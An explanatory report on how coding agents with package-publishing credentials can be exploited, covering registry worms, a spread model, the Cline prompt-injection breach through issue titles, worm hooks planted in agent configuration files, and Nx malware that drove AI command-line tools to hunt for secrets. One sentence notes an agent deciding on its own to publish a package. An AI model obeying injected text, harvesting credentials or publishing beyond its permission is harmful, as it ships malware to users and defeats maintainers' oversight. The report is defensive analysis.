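# Coding agents with package-publishing credentials, and how trusted publishing and approval steps limit them

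## How is a package published, and what gives someone the right to publish it?

A package registry is a public service from which developers' tools download code written by others. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, which GitHub owns, and Python programmers use PyPI, the Python Package Index, which the Python Software Foundation runs. Each package in a registry has a name, a series of numbered versions, and one or more maintainers, whose registry accounts are allowed to publish new versions. Nobody at npm or PyPI reads a new version before it is released, so anyone allowed to publish a popular package can put code on many strangers' machines, often within minutes.

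Many maintainers now work with coding agents, which are AI models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little or no human input between them. Such an agent often runs on the same machine that stores the credentials the maintainer uses to publish. The way a package is released determines what the agent could do with those credentials.

### Versions, dependencies and install scripts

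A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs, called dependencies, in a file named package.json. Those packages have their own dependencies, so installing one can bring in hundreds. The list usually gives a range of versions for each package. For example, "^1.4.0" accepts 1.4.0 and any later version that still begins with 1. A new release within the range can therefore enter a project without the owner deciding to add it. Most projects slow this down with a lock file, which records the exact versions in use and stays the same until a person or an update tool changes it.

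Some tools also delay updating to new versions. GitHub reports that since July 2026 its update bot, Dependabot, has held back ordinary updates until a version is three days old. The blogger Robert notes that pnpm, a rival to npm's own installer, waits 24 hours by default, while npm's delay is off unless the user turns it on.

Bad releases are hard to undo. According to npm, its registry never accepts the same package name and version number twice, even after a maintainer has removed the first upload. A maintainer who has published something harmful must publish a fix under a higher version number, which doesn't help machines that have already run the harmful version.

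Installing a package can also run code from it, in what is called an install script. Very few packages need one, mostly those that must compile a component for the user's machine. Yet for years npm automatically ran the install scripts of every direct and indirect dependency, a default that Nesbitt (2026) criticizes in *npm's defaults are bad*. Nesbitt's example is the compromise of axios, a widely used package for making web requests. The attacker added a new dependency to axios, and that dependency's install script put a remote-control program on the machines of people who installed axios.

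Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also blocks the automatic compilation that some packages trigger without having a script of their own, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Approvals go into package.json, and by default each covers only the version the developer reviewed, according to npm.

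This blocks the fastest way for malicious code to run, but other ways remain. Machines with older versions of npm still run the scripts. Malicious code can also run later, when somebody starts the program that contains it. The list of approvals is an ordinary part of package.json, so an agent allowed to edit the project can add to the list.

### One release from a laptop

In an invented example, Ines maintains quillcount, a package that counts the words in a document. To fix a bug in version 1.4.2, she corrects a line of code and changes the version number to 1.4.3. She then types `npm login`, which opens a browser where she gives her password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key (two-factor authentication, or 2FA). Since December 2025, logging in has created a two-hour session, and npm enforces 2FA for publishing during that session, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens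 revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

Ines then types `npm publish`. On her laptop, npm first runs any preparation scripts the project defines, such as one that translates the source into plain JavaScript. npm's *scripts* gives the order. npm then packs the folder into an archive and uploads it. The archive comes from the folder on Ines's disk, and npm does not compare it with the public repository where other people read quillcount's source. Code can therefore reach users without ever appearing in the repository.

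When version 1.4.3 arrives, the registry moves a label called "latest" to it. A plain `npm install quillcount` installs whichever version has that label, according to the manual page *npm-publish(1) Publish a package*. Anyone who runs that command then gets the new code, and so does anyone who installs another package that depends on quillcount with the version range "^1.4.0".

A Python release looks much the same. The maintainer builds the archive with one command and uploads it with another, usually through a tool called Twine, as Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Twine* shows. Twine can ask for the credential each time, but many people store it, commonly in a file named .pypirc in the home directory. Python Packaging User Guide's *The .pypirc file* warns that this file holds the credential in plain text, and recommends a keyring, the operating system's store for passwords. Python's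 narrower counterpart to install scripts is a package's build code, which the installer runs when it installs from source but not when it installs a ready-built file.

### The same release from CI

Larger projects usually publish through continuous integration (CI) rather than from a laptop. CI servers build, test and often release code automatically when a repository changes. A file in the repository, called the workflow, defines which steps the CI service runs and when. GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions, and GitHub's *Publish Node.js packages* contains a complete release workflow of about twenty lines.

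Suppose quillcount uses it. Ines merges the correction into the main branch and creates a release named v1.4.3 on GitHub's website. That event starts the workflow, which runs on a fresh server without waiting for a person at any step. The server copies the repository, installs Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) and writes a configuration file that makes npm read its token from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. It then runs `npm ci`, which installs the exact dependencies in the lock file. Finally, it runs `npm publish`. For this step only, GitHub sets the variable to a publish token that Ines previously saved in the repository's settings. The upload includes a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository and workflow that built the version.

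Confining the token to the last step only partly protects it. During that step, npm runs quillcount's preparation scripts, which typically call build tools installed in the previous step. Those tools start with the token in their environment, which gives other people's code access to Ines's publishing right. GitHub's example also specifies Node.js 20, which comes with npm 10, so a project that copies the example unchanged still runs its dependencies' install scripts on the server that will publish.

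### Credentials that can cause a release

Five kinds of credential can put quillcount 1.4.4 on strangers' machines.

- An npm login session, which lasts two hours and still needs the second factor to publish.
- A granular access token, a secret string for npm. Its creator chooses the packages it covers, whether it may write, and when it expires. According to npm's *About access tokens*, the creator can also let it skip 2FA, and that choice overrides the 2FA settings of the account and the package. Automation has relied on these bypass-2FA tokens because a server cannot touch a hardware key. npm plans to end direct publishing with them in January 2027, after which they can only queue a version for a maintainer's approval.
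- A PyPI API token, which covers either all of a user's projects or a single one, as Python Software Foundation's *PyPI now supports uploading via API token* (2019) describes.
- A secret stored in CI. This is generally one of the two tokens above, kept in the settings of a repository or a whole organisation.
- A GitHub credential that can push a tag (a name attached to one state of the code, such as v1.4.4) or create a release.

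According to Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the GitHub recommendations for npm maintainers* (2026), a registry treats anyone who presents a maintainer's token as that maintainer, with all the maintainer's rights. The registry cannot distinguish an upload by the maintainer from one by a script, an agent or a thief.

Anyone who can create a release in quillcount's GitHub repository can publish the package to npm without ever seeing an npm token, because a new release starts a workflow that publishes with a stored token. People easily overlook the GitHub credential because it has nothing to do with npm or PyPI. Trusted publishing removes the stored token but leaves this route open. The registry accepts the CI job's signed identity instead of a token, and the job still starts when somebody creates a release.

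Such credentials are common on developers' machines, and many give broad access. According to GitHub (2022), a classic personal access token works on every repository its owner can open and may never expire. The fine-grained tokens GitHub introduced that year do expire, and they cover only chosen repositories and permissions. An SSH key, the file many developers use to send code to GitHub, also gives read and write access to everything its owner can reach, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*. If Ines helps maintain thirty packages, one key on the laptop may be able to start the release workflows for all of them.

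GitHub explains that a workflow receives a stored secret only if the workflow file names that secret. But people with write access to a repository can usually edit its workflow files, so, according to GitHub's *Secure use reference*, any user who can write to a repository can read all the secrets in it. A credential for pushing code can therefore also be used to read a publish token stored there, though secrets tied to a protected release environment can be harder to reach.

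GitHub restricts the temporary token that each CI job receives. According to GitHub, the token works on one repository and expires when the job ends. A tag pushed with it doesn't start another workflow, a rule meant to prevent endless loops. However, the token can start workflows that allow a manual start, if it has the permission. The rule also doesn't apply if the project gives the job a personal access token instead, which GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* suggests for anyone who wants one workflow to start another.

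Owners can also set rules on who may start which workflows. GitHub (2026) described these rules in its security plans for the year, using the example of release workflows that any contributor with write access can start by hand, and introduced them in June. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that a month later GitHub began to hold suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them. An ordinary release by an agent with Ines's credentials would probably not look malicious enough to be held.

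### How a coding agent comes to hold these rights

A coding agent consists of a model and a program around it. The model receives a task in words and proposes an action, such as reading a file or running the tests. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. Neither needs its own publishing credential, because a program started from Ines's account usually has Ines's access.

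When one program starts another, the new one automatically receives a copy of its environment variables, including any secrets. Security Boulevard's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code* (2026) explains that once cloud credentials are in Claude Code's environment, every command Claude Code starts can act as their owner, within whatever limits the cloud provider has set. A publish token in an environment variable is passed on the same way. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, describes this behavior in Codex and thinks most developers never change the default.

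An agent running under Ines's account can also open any file Ines can open, unless something blocks its access. Those files may include publishing tokens, which can be stored in .npmrc for npm and .pypirc for PyPI. The agent can also use Ines's login sessions. If Ines has logged in to GitHub from the command line, a `git push` by the agent goes out under Ines's name.

Other agents run inside CI, where they review changes or repair failing tests. OpenAI's *Codex manual* describes this use of Codex. An agent in CI can get the job's temporary GitHub token and any secrets that the workflow passes to the agent's step.

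The makers of coding agents supply some barriers. Anthropic states that in Claude Code's Manual mode, commands that do more than read need the user's approval, unless the user has already allowed them. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, Codex runs on a developer's machine in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, and starts with network access off. Without a network, neither `npm publish` nor `git push` can work. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows that Codex can also pass on only chosen environment variables. McCanna goes further in *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* and runs the agent under a separate user account that cannot open the files with secrets.

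How much these barriers protect depends on the task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox allows writing only in the project's folder and a few others. That limit alone does not stop a command from reading a token elsewhere on the disk. A developer who wants the agent to install packages and push its changes has to give it some network access. People who approve dozens of commands an hour tend to make the approvals permanent.

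### Reading the token, using it, or changing what it will publish

"The agent has publishing rights" can describe three different situations, and a safeguard that works in one may be useless in another.

An agent may be able to read the token, which is stored in Ines's .npmrc file or in an environment variable. The token can then end up in the model's context, a log file or a message to another server. A copied token works from any machine until it expires or Ines revokes it, unless Ines has restricted it to certain network addresses. Someone who never had access to the laptop could therefore use it after the agent's session ends.

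An agent may be able to run a command that uses the token even if it cannot read the token. For example, Twine can retrieve the token from a keyring automatically, or a new release on GitHub can trigger the use of a token stored in GitHub's settings. One command is enough to publish a bad release such as version 1.4.4, which does damage even if nobody stole the token. The important safeguard here is a step that interrupts the command, such as a request for a hardware key that the agent cannot touch.

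An agent may instead be able to change the code or the workflow that a release will use, in which case it needs no publishing credential. It edits a source file, a dependency or a build script, and Ines publishes the result in good faith, using 2FA and an uncompromised token. An altered build script can also expose the token, because it runs during `npm publish`, when the token is within reach. Projects can require a named reviewer for changes to workflow files, and GitHub's fine-grained tokens have a separate permission for editing them. Ordinary source code has no such special status, and people use coding agents to change it.

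An agent on Ines's laptop with default access to files and an open network is probably in all three positions. An agent on a remote server that can only propose changes for review can't read the token or run a release, but it can still write code that Ines approves in a hurry and ships to everyone who installs quillcount.

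## How does a registry worm spread, and what do coding agents change?

A registry worm is malware that steals publishing rights from the machines that install it, then uses those rights to publish more infected packages. Suppose one has infected a build tool that quillcount depends on. Ines updates the tool on her laptop, and the worm runs during installation. It finds a publish token that works without a second factor, downloads the current version of quillcount, adds a copy of itself and uploads the result as version 1.4.4.

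Every project that accepts "^1.4.0" can now install the infected version. Some people who install it maintain their own packages, and the worm does the same on their machines. The attacker has nothing more to do after the first infection. quillcount still counts words correctly, so its users have little reason to look inside the package.

### Three worms in eleven months

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025 and infected over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The worm searched each machine for credentials, used them to log in to npm as the developer, and published infected versions of that developer's other packages. It also stole GitHub credentials and cloud service keys. GitHub learned of the attack on September 14, according to its *Our plan for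 a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed on November 24, 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages in 1,092 versions, with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. For each npm token it found, the worm infected up to 100 of the owner's packages. Datadog saw the last infected package appear at 6 p.m. UTC the same day, but the security company Wiz was still seeing new victims a week later. According to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, copies in companies' private registries and in code editor extensions kept the worm active for weeks.

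ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud 2.0, was faster. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, Likhith (2026) counted 2,212 infected versions of 444 packages in under four hours on August 4, 2026. Integrity360 (2026) gives slightly higher totals of 2,251 versions and 452 packages. The outbreak began with eleven packages belonging to one maintainer. The best known is keyv, a small data-storage library with over 150 million downloads a week. An attacker had taken over the maintainer's GitHub account and released the infected versions through the projects' own workflows. The worm then published infected versions of the other 433 packages itself, using credentials from at least a dozen unrelated organisations. The first appeared three minutes after the infected keyv.

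Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the same loop in two other attacks of 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud and Tensorlake.

### A simple model of the spread

Whether a worm takes off depends on how many new packages each infected package leads to. Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases and call the number R. For a registry worm it is roughly

R = n × c × k × a

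- n is the number of machines that run the infected version before the registry removes it.
- c is the share of those machines that hold usable publishing rights.
- k is the number of packages, not yet infected, that each of those machines can publish.
- a is the chance that an attempt to publish goes live.

In a hypothetical example, an infected package runs on 200 machines, one in a hundred of them can publish, each of those can publish five packages, and every attempt succeeds. Each infected package then infects R = 200 × 0.01 × 5 × 1 = 10 more. Starting from one package, the total after three rounds is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111.

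Now suppose that only one attempt in twenty goes live, perhaps because most releases need a person's approval. With a = 0.05, R falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of two packages, including the first. If instead every attempt succeeds but each machine can publish only one package (a = 1, k = 1), R is 2. The outbreak still grows, but far more slowly, reaching 15 packages after three rounds instead of 1,111.

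The incident reports give some idea of the real values. The download figures in headlines are a poor guide to n. The infected keyv was version 6.0.0, so a project with the range "^5.0.0" would not have installed it. Likhith, who works for the CI monitoring company StepSecurity, searched about 44,000 public jobs from an eight-hour period for contact with the attackers' server. Apart from StepSecurity's own tests, only ten jobs had made contact, all from one project.

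How long an infected version stays available also affects n. npm receives over 30,000 packages a day and scans every version for malware, according to GitHub, but a person confirms each finding before npm acts on it. Withdrawing keyv 6.0.0 took about 100 minutes.

For c, having just any npm credential isn't enough. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reports that ChainDrop's main way of publishing needed a token that could both write packages and bypass 2FA. CI servers matter as well as laptops. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) estimates that only 23% of that worm's infections were on developers' machines. Most of the others seem to have been on CI servers.

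ChainDrop's k was probably much higher than the five in the example. If exactly twelve organisations' credentials published the 433 packages, each organisation accounted for about 36 on average. Most of the packages belong to a few large collections, with 141 names beginning with @servicetitan and another 152 beginning with @onereach or @or-sdk. ChainDrop seems to have spread through a fairly small number of credentials that could each publish a large number of packages.

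GitHub responded to the first Shai-Hulud worm by removing infected packages, which lowered the factor n, and by blocking uploads that resembled the malware, which lowered the factor a.

### Where the model misleads

The model multiplies averages, which describe hardly any real package. If 99 packages each run on 20 machines before removal and one runs on 18,020, the average is still 200, so with the other figures unchanged R is still 10. But each of the 99 small packages leads to only one more on average, and many such chains would die out by chance. The large package leads to 901 more. Whether there is an outbreak therefore depends on whether the worm reaches the large package.

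Real registries are about this uneven. Weekly downloads of ChainDrop's first eleven packages ranged from 975 to over 150 million. Wiz found that two packages caused over 60% of the Shai-Hulud 2.0 infections, and concluded that removing only a few packages could greatly reduce the damage. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues showing that a small set of maintainers accounts for much of npm's risk. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that a small number of packages likewise pass ordinary security flaws on to a very large number of others.

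Infecting many packages doesn't guarantee many installs. The largest collections that ChainDrop infected were companies' design systems and development kits, many of which are probably used mainly by the company that makes them and its customers. With one stolen credential, the worm can infect 141 packages that few outsiders install. A second credential from the same company adds nothing, because the worm has already infected every package that credential can publish.

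Stolen credentials can also remain usable after the outbreak. In the model, the worm uses a token within minutes, on the machine where it found the token. A thief can instead keep the token and publish from another machine months later. Wiz found that over 60% of the npm tokens leaked by Shai-Hulud 2.0 were still valid about a week after the attack.

A single R is also not enough when a worm has two ways to spread, as ChainDrop did. It could publish infected packages, and it could use stolen GitHub credentials to add files to repositories, infecting people who opened those repositories. Suppose each infected package leads to 0.6 more packages and 0.6 repositories, and each infected repository does the same. With either route alone, the worm would die out, but together they produce 1.2 new infections for each old one, so it grows. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM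 Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) works through a similar case with two classes of AI agent. Neither class could sustain the spread alone, but the combined R is 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists on them reduces it to 0.381.

### What npm 12 does to n

All three worms ran through install scripts, which npm 12 blocks by default. Wiz traced 99% of the Shai-Hulud 2.0 infections to a script that npm ran at the start of an installation. If every machine had used npm 12 with its default settings, and the worm had stayed the same, n in the invented example would have dropped from 200 to about 2, and R from 10 to 0.1.

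To get R from 10 to below 1 by this means alone, more than nine in ten of the machines must block the script, so nearly everyone would have to upgrade. ChainDrop struck in August 2026, the month after npm 12 came out. It still relied on an install script, and it found enough machines that ran it. According to Robert, two other installers, pnpm and Bun, have blocked dependencies' scripts since January 2025.

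Developers can also turn the protection off for individual packages. OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* (2026) lists popular packages that use install scripts for good reasons, including the build tool esbuild, which has 200 million downloads a week. The article calls the change the most important one npm could make, but predicts that developers whose builds keep breaking will soon approve scripts by reflex.

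An approval normally covers only one version, so npm blocks a worm's new release of an approved package until someone approves that release too. This is a real obstacle if the approver checks what changed, but it offers little protection if a person, or a coding agent repairing the build, approves whatever makes the build work.

heise online's *npm tackles its riskiest security issues* points out that npm 12 also doesn't stop malicious code in a package's ordinary code. But hours or days may pass between installing a package and using it, and the registry may have removed the version by then, so n still falls.

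The delay is much shorter on a machine that installs a package and tests it immediately. CI servers do this routinely, and so does a coding agent that updates a dependency and checks that nothing broke. I therefore expect npm 12 to protect those machines less than it protects a laptop whose owner updates packages but doesn't run them until later.

A waiting period for new versions works against both methods. A tool that waited a day before installing any new version would not have installed keyv 6.0.0.

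### More installs, and credentials in more places

Coding agents probably raise n, because they install packages at any hour, with no person there to hesitate over an unfamiliar name. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) discusses how AI coding tools could amplify supply-chain attacks in this way. Nobody seems to have counted how many installs in these outbreaks came from agents, so the size of the effect is a guess.

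ChainDrop showed what unattended installs can do without any agent. The ten CI jobs that Likhith found belonged to Backstage, a widely used tool for building developer portals. Backstage's lock file hadn't changed, but its tests create a new application each time and install the latest version of everything, outside the lock file. One of those jobs contacted the attackers' server at 09:40, five minutes after the infected keyv appeared. An agent that sets up a new project installs packages in much the same way.

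The worm gained little from Backstage, though. The affected workflows used no stored secrets, only GitHub's temporary token, and Likhith found no evidence that any credentials were lost. In the model, those machines added to n, but their c was zero. Agents that work in disposable containers without credentials could likewise multiply a package's downloads without changing R.

A worm's spread depends on the number of machines that both run the infected version and can publish. On Ines's laptop, an install script can read the same files whether Ines or an agent typed the command, so the agent makes a difference only if it installs packages that Ines wouldn't have, or installs them sooner. It makes a bigger difference when Ines gives credentials to a machine that previously had none, such as one running a CI job in which an agent repairs tests and pushes the result. That would raise c. None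 of the incident reports measures how many developers do this, though it could plausibly be many.

The theft of credentials for AI tools is better documented. According to Likhith, ChainDrop looked for saved logins for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding tools. Those logins are valuable to a thief, but they don't give the right to publish on npm, so stealing them doesn't raise R unless they lead to something else that does.

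Agents could also raise k, because giving an agent one token for thirty packages is easier than giving it thirty narrow ones, and a worm that steals that token can publish to all thirty. This too is an inference. Agents aren't needed to explain the very wide reach of the credentials in ChainDrop, since companies already publish large collections from one account.

As for a, an agent makes no difference to a worm that has already stolen a bypass-2FA token.

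### Malware in agent configuration files

The clearest documented change is that worms now use coding agents' configuration files to start again. Claude Code and similar tools read settings from the project folder. Those settings can include hooks, which are commands the tool runs automatically, for example at the start of a session. Developers use hooks for tasks such as preparing the environment. The code editor VS Code can also run a task automatically when somebody opens a folder.

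ChainDrop added such files to its victims' repositories. Datadog found that it could write them to as many as 50 branches per repository. The changes carried the author name "claude", according to Likhith, so a maintainer skimming the history could easily mistake them for an AI assistant's. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), a public record of the malware, warns that the hooks run when a developer or an AI coding agent opens a copy of the repository. Nobody needs to install a package, so npm 12's block doesn't apply. The files also stay in the repository after npm removes every infected version.

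In ChainDrop, however, the hook for Claude Code seems not to have worked. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that both hooks started a small loader that looked for the main malware in the loader's own folder. The worm had put the main malware in only one of the two folders, so opening the project in VS Code infected the machine, while starting Claude Code only ran the loader. ChainDrop is good evidence that attackers want to spread through coding agents, but not that they have succeeded.

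In October 2026, the German site dasTECHNO reported that a later worm, known as testmetest, had taken over 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) says the worm starts through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code.

VS Code's history suggests this will be hard to eliminate. Microsoft turned automatic tasks off by default in January 2026, after months of attacks. OpenSourceMalware reports that attackers still use them successfully, because many developers have turned the feature back on or use other tools that do so. It adds that most of the large attacks it saw in 2026 used VS Code's task and settings files to spread further.

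A more careful AI model is no defence against any of this, because the program around the model runs the hook without consulting the model. The useful defences are the same as for any file that can run code: reviewing changes to it, and not running it automatically in a newly downloaded project.

### Spread that depends on a model's decisions

Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop consist of ordinary code, which runs the same instructions on every machine it infects. A different kind of worm could consist partly of text written to persuade an agent that reads it to publish a package containing the same text, which other agents would then read. The spread of such a worm does depend on the model's behaviour, so R needs a fifth factor, the chance that an agent follows the text's instructions.

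A worm that spreads through npm or PyPI by persuading one agent after another does not seem to have appeared so far, but parts of such an attack have happened. Attackers reached the publish token of the coding agent Cline with the help of prompt injection, text written so that an AI model follows it as an instruction. An agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 decided to publish a package itself.

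*AgentWorm* (2026) tests a worm in the laboratory in a different setting, where it passes from one AI agent to another through the messages and files they share. The paper's projection assumes that each agent contacts five others in each round. The worm's success rate per contact was 0.84 with the model MiniMax-M2.5, which gives an R of 4.2, and 0.40 with Kimi-K2.5, which gives an R of 2. Changing the model more than halved R, though it would have made no difference to the spread of ChainDrop.

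Even with the more resistant model, however, each infected agent would infect well over one other on average. With five contacts per agent, the success rate would have to fall below 0.2 for the worm to die out. Five contacts is an assumption, and agents that message each other all day are much easier targets than maintainers' agents that occasionally install the same package, so I wouldn't apply these numbers to npm.

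Many developers use the same few models, which creates a risk that R doesn't capture. Suppose 200 agents with publishing rights read the same malicious text, and each has a 5% chance of obeying it. If they react independently, about ten will obey, and it is very unlikely that none will. If they are copies of one model and react alike, there is a 95% chance that none obey and a 5% chance that all 200 do. The average is ten in both cases, but in the second case an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works, and all 200 agents will then obey at once.

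Real agents would fall between these extremes because their instructions, permissions and tasks differ. Matsuoka considers correlated failure one of the main reasons to worry about attacks on agents. But in evidence up to August 5, 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of the full scenario, in which many agents carry a hidden instruction and then act on it together. The agents' similarity could also help defenders. If the company that runs the model corrects the model's behaviour, all 200 agents may become safer on the same day, whereas npm 12 protects a machine only after somebody installs it there.

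## How have outsiders reached publish tokens through coding agents?

On February 17, 2026, someone outside the project published a new npm version of Cline, a coding agent with about five million installs. Until February 9, Cline's developers had used another agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. The attacker probably got a publish token through that agent, even though the agent didn't have one itself.

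### An agent that read strangers' bug reports

Cline's developers added the sorting agent on December 21, 2025. Whenever someone opened a GitHub issue (a bug report or request), a workflow started Anthropic's Claude, gave it the issue's title and asked it to investigate and reply. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the CI server.

This made prompt injection easy. A stranger could word an issue title as a technical instruction, and Claude might carry it out. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude carried out the instruction in every attempt (*Clinejection*, 2026).

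The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change any code, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The only secret it could reach directly was the API key used to run Claude.

However, workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, a store of files that later jobs can reuse instead of downloading again. Every night, another workflow built a preview version of Cline using dependencies from the cache and published it with stored tokens. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the tokens.

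Cline's ordinary release job didn't use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens were just as powerful. The two stores for Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher, so a token for the preview extension could also release the main one. npm can limit a token to a single package, but Cline published its nightly and ordinary command-line versions under the same package name. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but a thief with the npm token could skip that step by uploading straight to the registry.

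### From the warning to the release

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email, and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. The only reply was an automatic ticket number. Khan published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

By then somebody else had already used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and found an issue from January 28 with an injected instruction in its title. The wording followed Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the repository. The same account opened and closed more test issues over the next three days. Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between January 31 and February 3, which cache tampering can cause.

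The thief therefore probably had the token for about two weeks before using it. The unauthorised release came eight days after Khan's article, but 20 days after the malicious issue. The issue led Claude to a program that has since disappeared from GitHub. Bargury could not examine it, so this account of what it did is an inference, though a strong one.

After Khan's article, Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension stores, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the stolen one active. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

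Cline had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. According to Cline, the page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. Running a harmless command with the exposed token would have been a better test, because it would have shown that npm still accepted the token.

### What cline@2.3.0 did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, the thief published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change from the previous release was a new install script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer.

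StepSecurity noticed the release of Cline 2.3.0 after 14 minutes, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). A user account had published it rather than CI, and it had no provenance attestation. Yet it remained the current version for almost eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Cline deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later.

People and CI servers downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times, which is roughly the normal rate. The security company Socket estimates that Cline's npm package gets around 90,000 downloads a week (quoted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, 2026), or about 4,300 in eight hours.

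Cline's advisory rates the severity of this as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith considers it dangerous to install OpenClaw secretly, because it has broad access to the machine and can run a background service that survives a restart. But The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs as saying that the script neither installed nor started that service.

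Bargury rejects the low rating and considers the breach to be of the highest severity. The damage seems to have been small, but only because the attacker chose to limit it. Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the same account had probed a test repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters. If the attacker had added a registry worm instead, thousands of machines might have run it, many of them belonging to developers.

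### What Cline changed, and the boundary it had missed

Cline removed the agents that read issues and code submissions, stopped using the cache in workflows that hold release credentials, and revoked the right token. It also said in its advisory that npm publishing now uses the CI job's signed OIDC identity.

It is unclear when that last change began. Likhith found that earlier legitimate releases had already come through trusted publishing, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also describes the attacker as bypassing a process already in place. If they are right, Cline had adopted this safer method but still allowed publishing with tokens. Plate advises turning off token publishing as well.

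Khan also recommended two changes that would have limited the damage. An agent that sorts issues shouldn't have tools for running arbitrary commands or editing files, because it doesn't need them. Nightly builds should have their own package name and a token that works only for that package. The attacker then couldn't have used the stolen npm token to publish to the package most users install.

Cline's developers had limited what the agent could do to the repository, but the release job also relied on cached files, which those limits didn't cover. To find out whether an agent can influence a release, a maintainer has to check who can write to each thing the publishing job reads, including source code, dependencies, cached files and the output of earlier jobs.

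Suppose Ines lets an agent with read-only access to the code label new issues for quillcount, and the release workflow takes packages from a shared cache. Any stranger who can open an issue then has a possible route to publishing quillcount. Ines can close that route by removing the cache from the release workflow, which makes each release take a few minutes longer.

A model that better resists prompt injection would also help, but it is a weaker barrier because an attacker can open issues for free and keep trying new wordings. Removing the connection between the two jobs works even if the model follows every injected instruction.

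### Nx: malware that put its victims' agents to work

Coding agents played a different part in the August 2025 compromise of Nx, also known as s1ngularity. Nx is a JavaScript build tool with about four million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). The attacker got Nx's publish token through an ordinary programming mistake in a workflow, with no agent involved. The Nx project introduced the mistake on August 21 and the attacker extracted the token three days later, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

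On August 26 the attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx packages, releasing 19 in about two hours. On each victim's machine, the malware collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens, and posted them in a public repository it created under the victim's name. It also searched for three AI command-line tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with approval prompts switched off and instructed it to list files likely to contain secrets.

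Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measures how well this worked, using data leaked from over a thousand victims. About half of the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the current project folder blocked almost a quarter of its interactions.

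Many of the remaining attempts failed because the tool had no working login, had run out of credit, or searched only the folder where Nx was installed and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI search sent out data in under a quarter of cases.

*Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) reports a laboratory test of four versions of the attacker's request on Claude and Gemini. The first asked openly for cryptocurrency wallets and key files. Claude always refused it, while Gemini always complied and listed 37,810 files in one run. The later versions hid their purpose better, but their results were erratic. One worked on Claude in two of ten runs and never worked on Gemini. Most of its failures on Claude happened because Claude didn't search far enough.

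These tests used one computer and few runs, on models from the summer of 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current tools. But the tests do show that counting refusals isn't enough, because an AI tool can agree to a malicious request and still find nothing, or refuse it once and carry it out on the next attempt.

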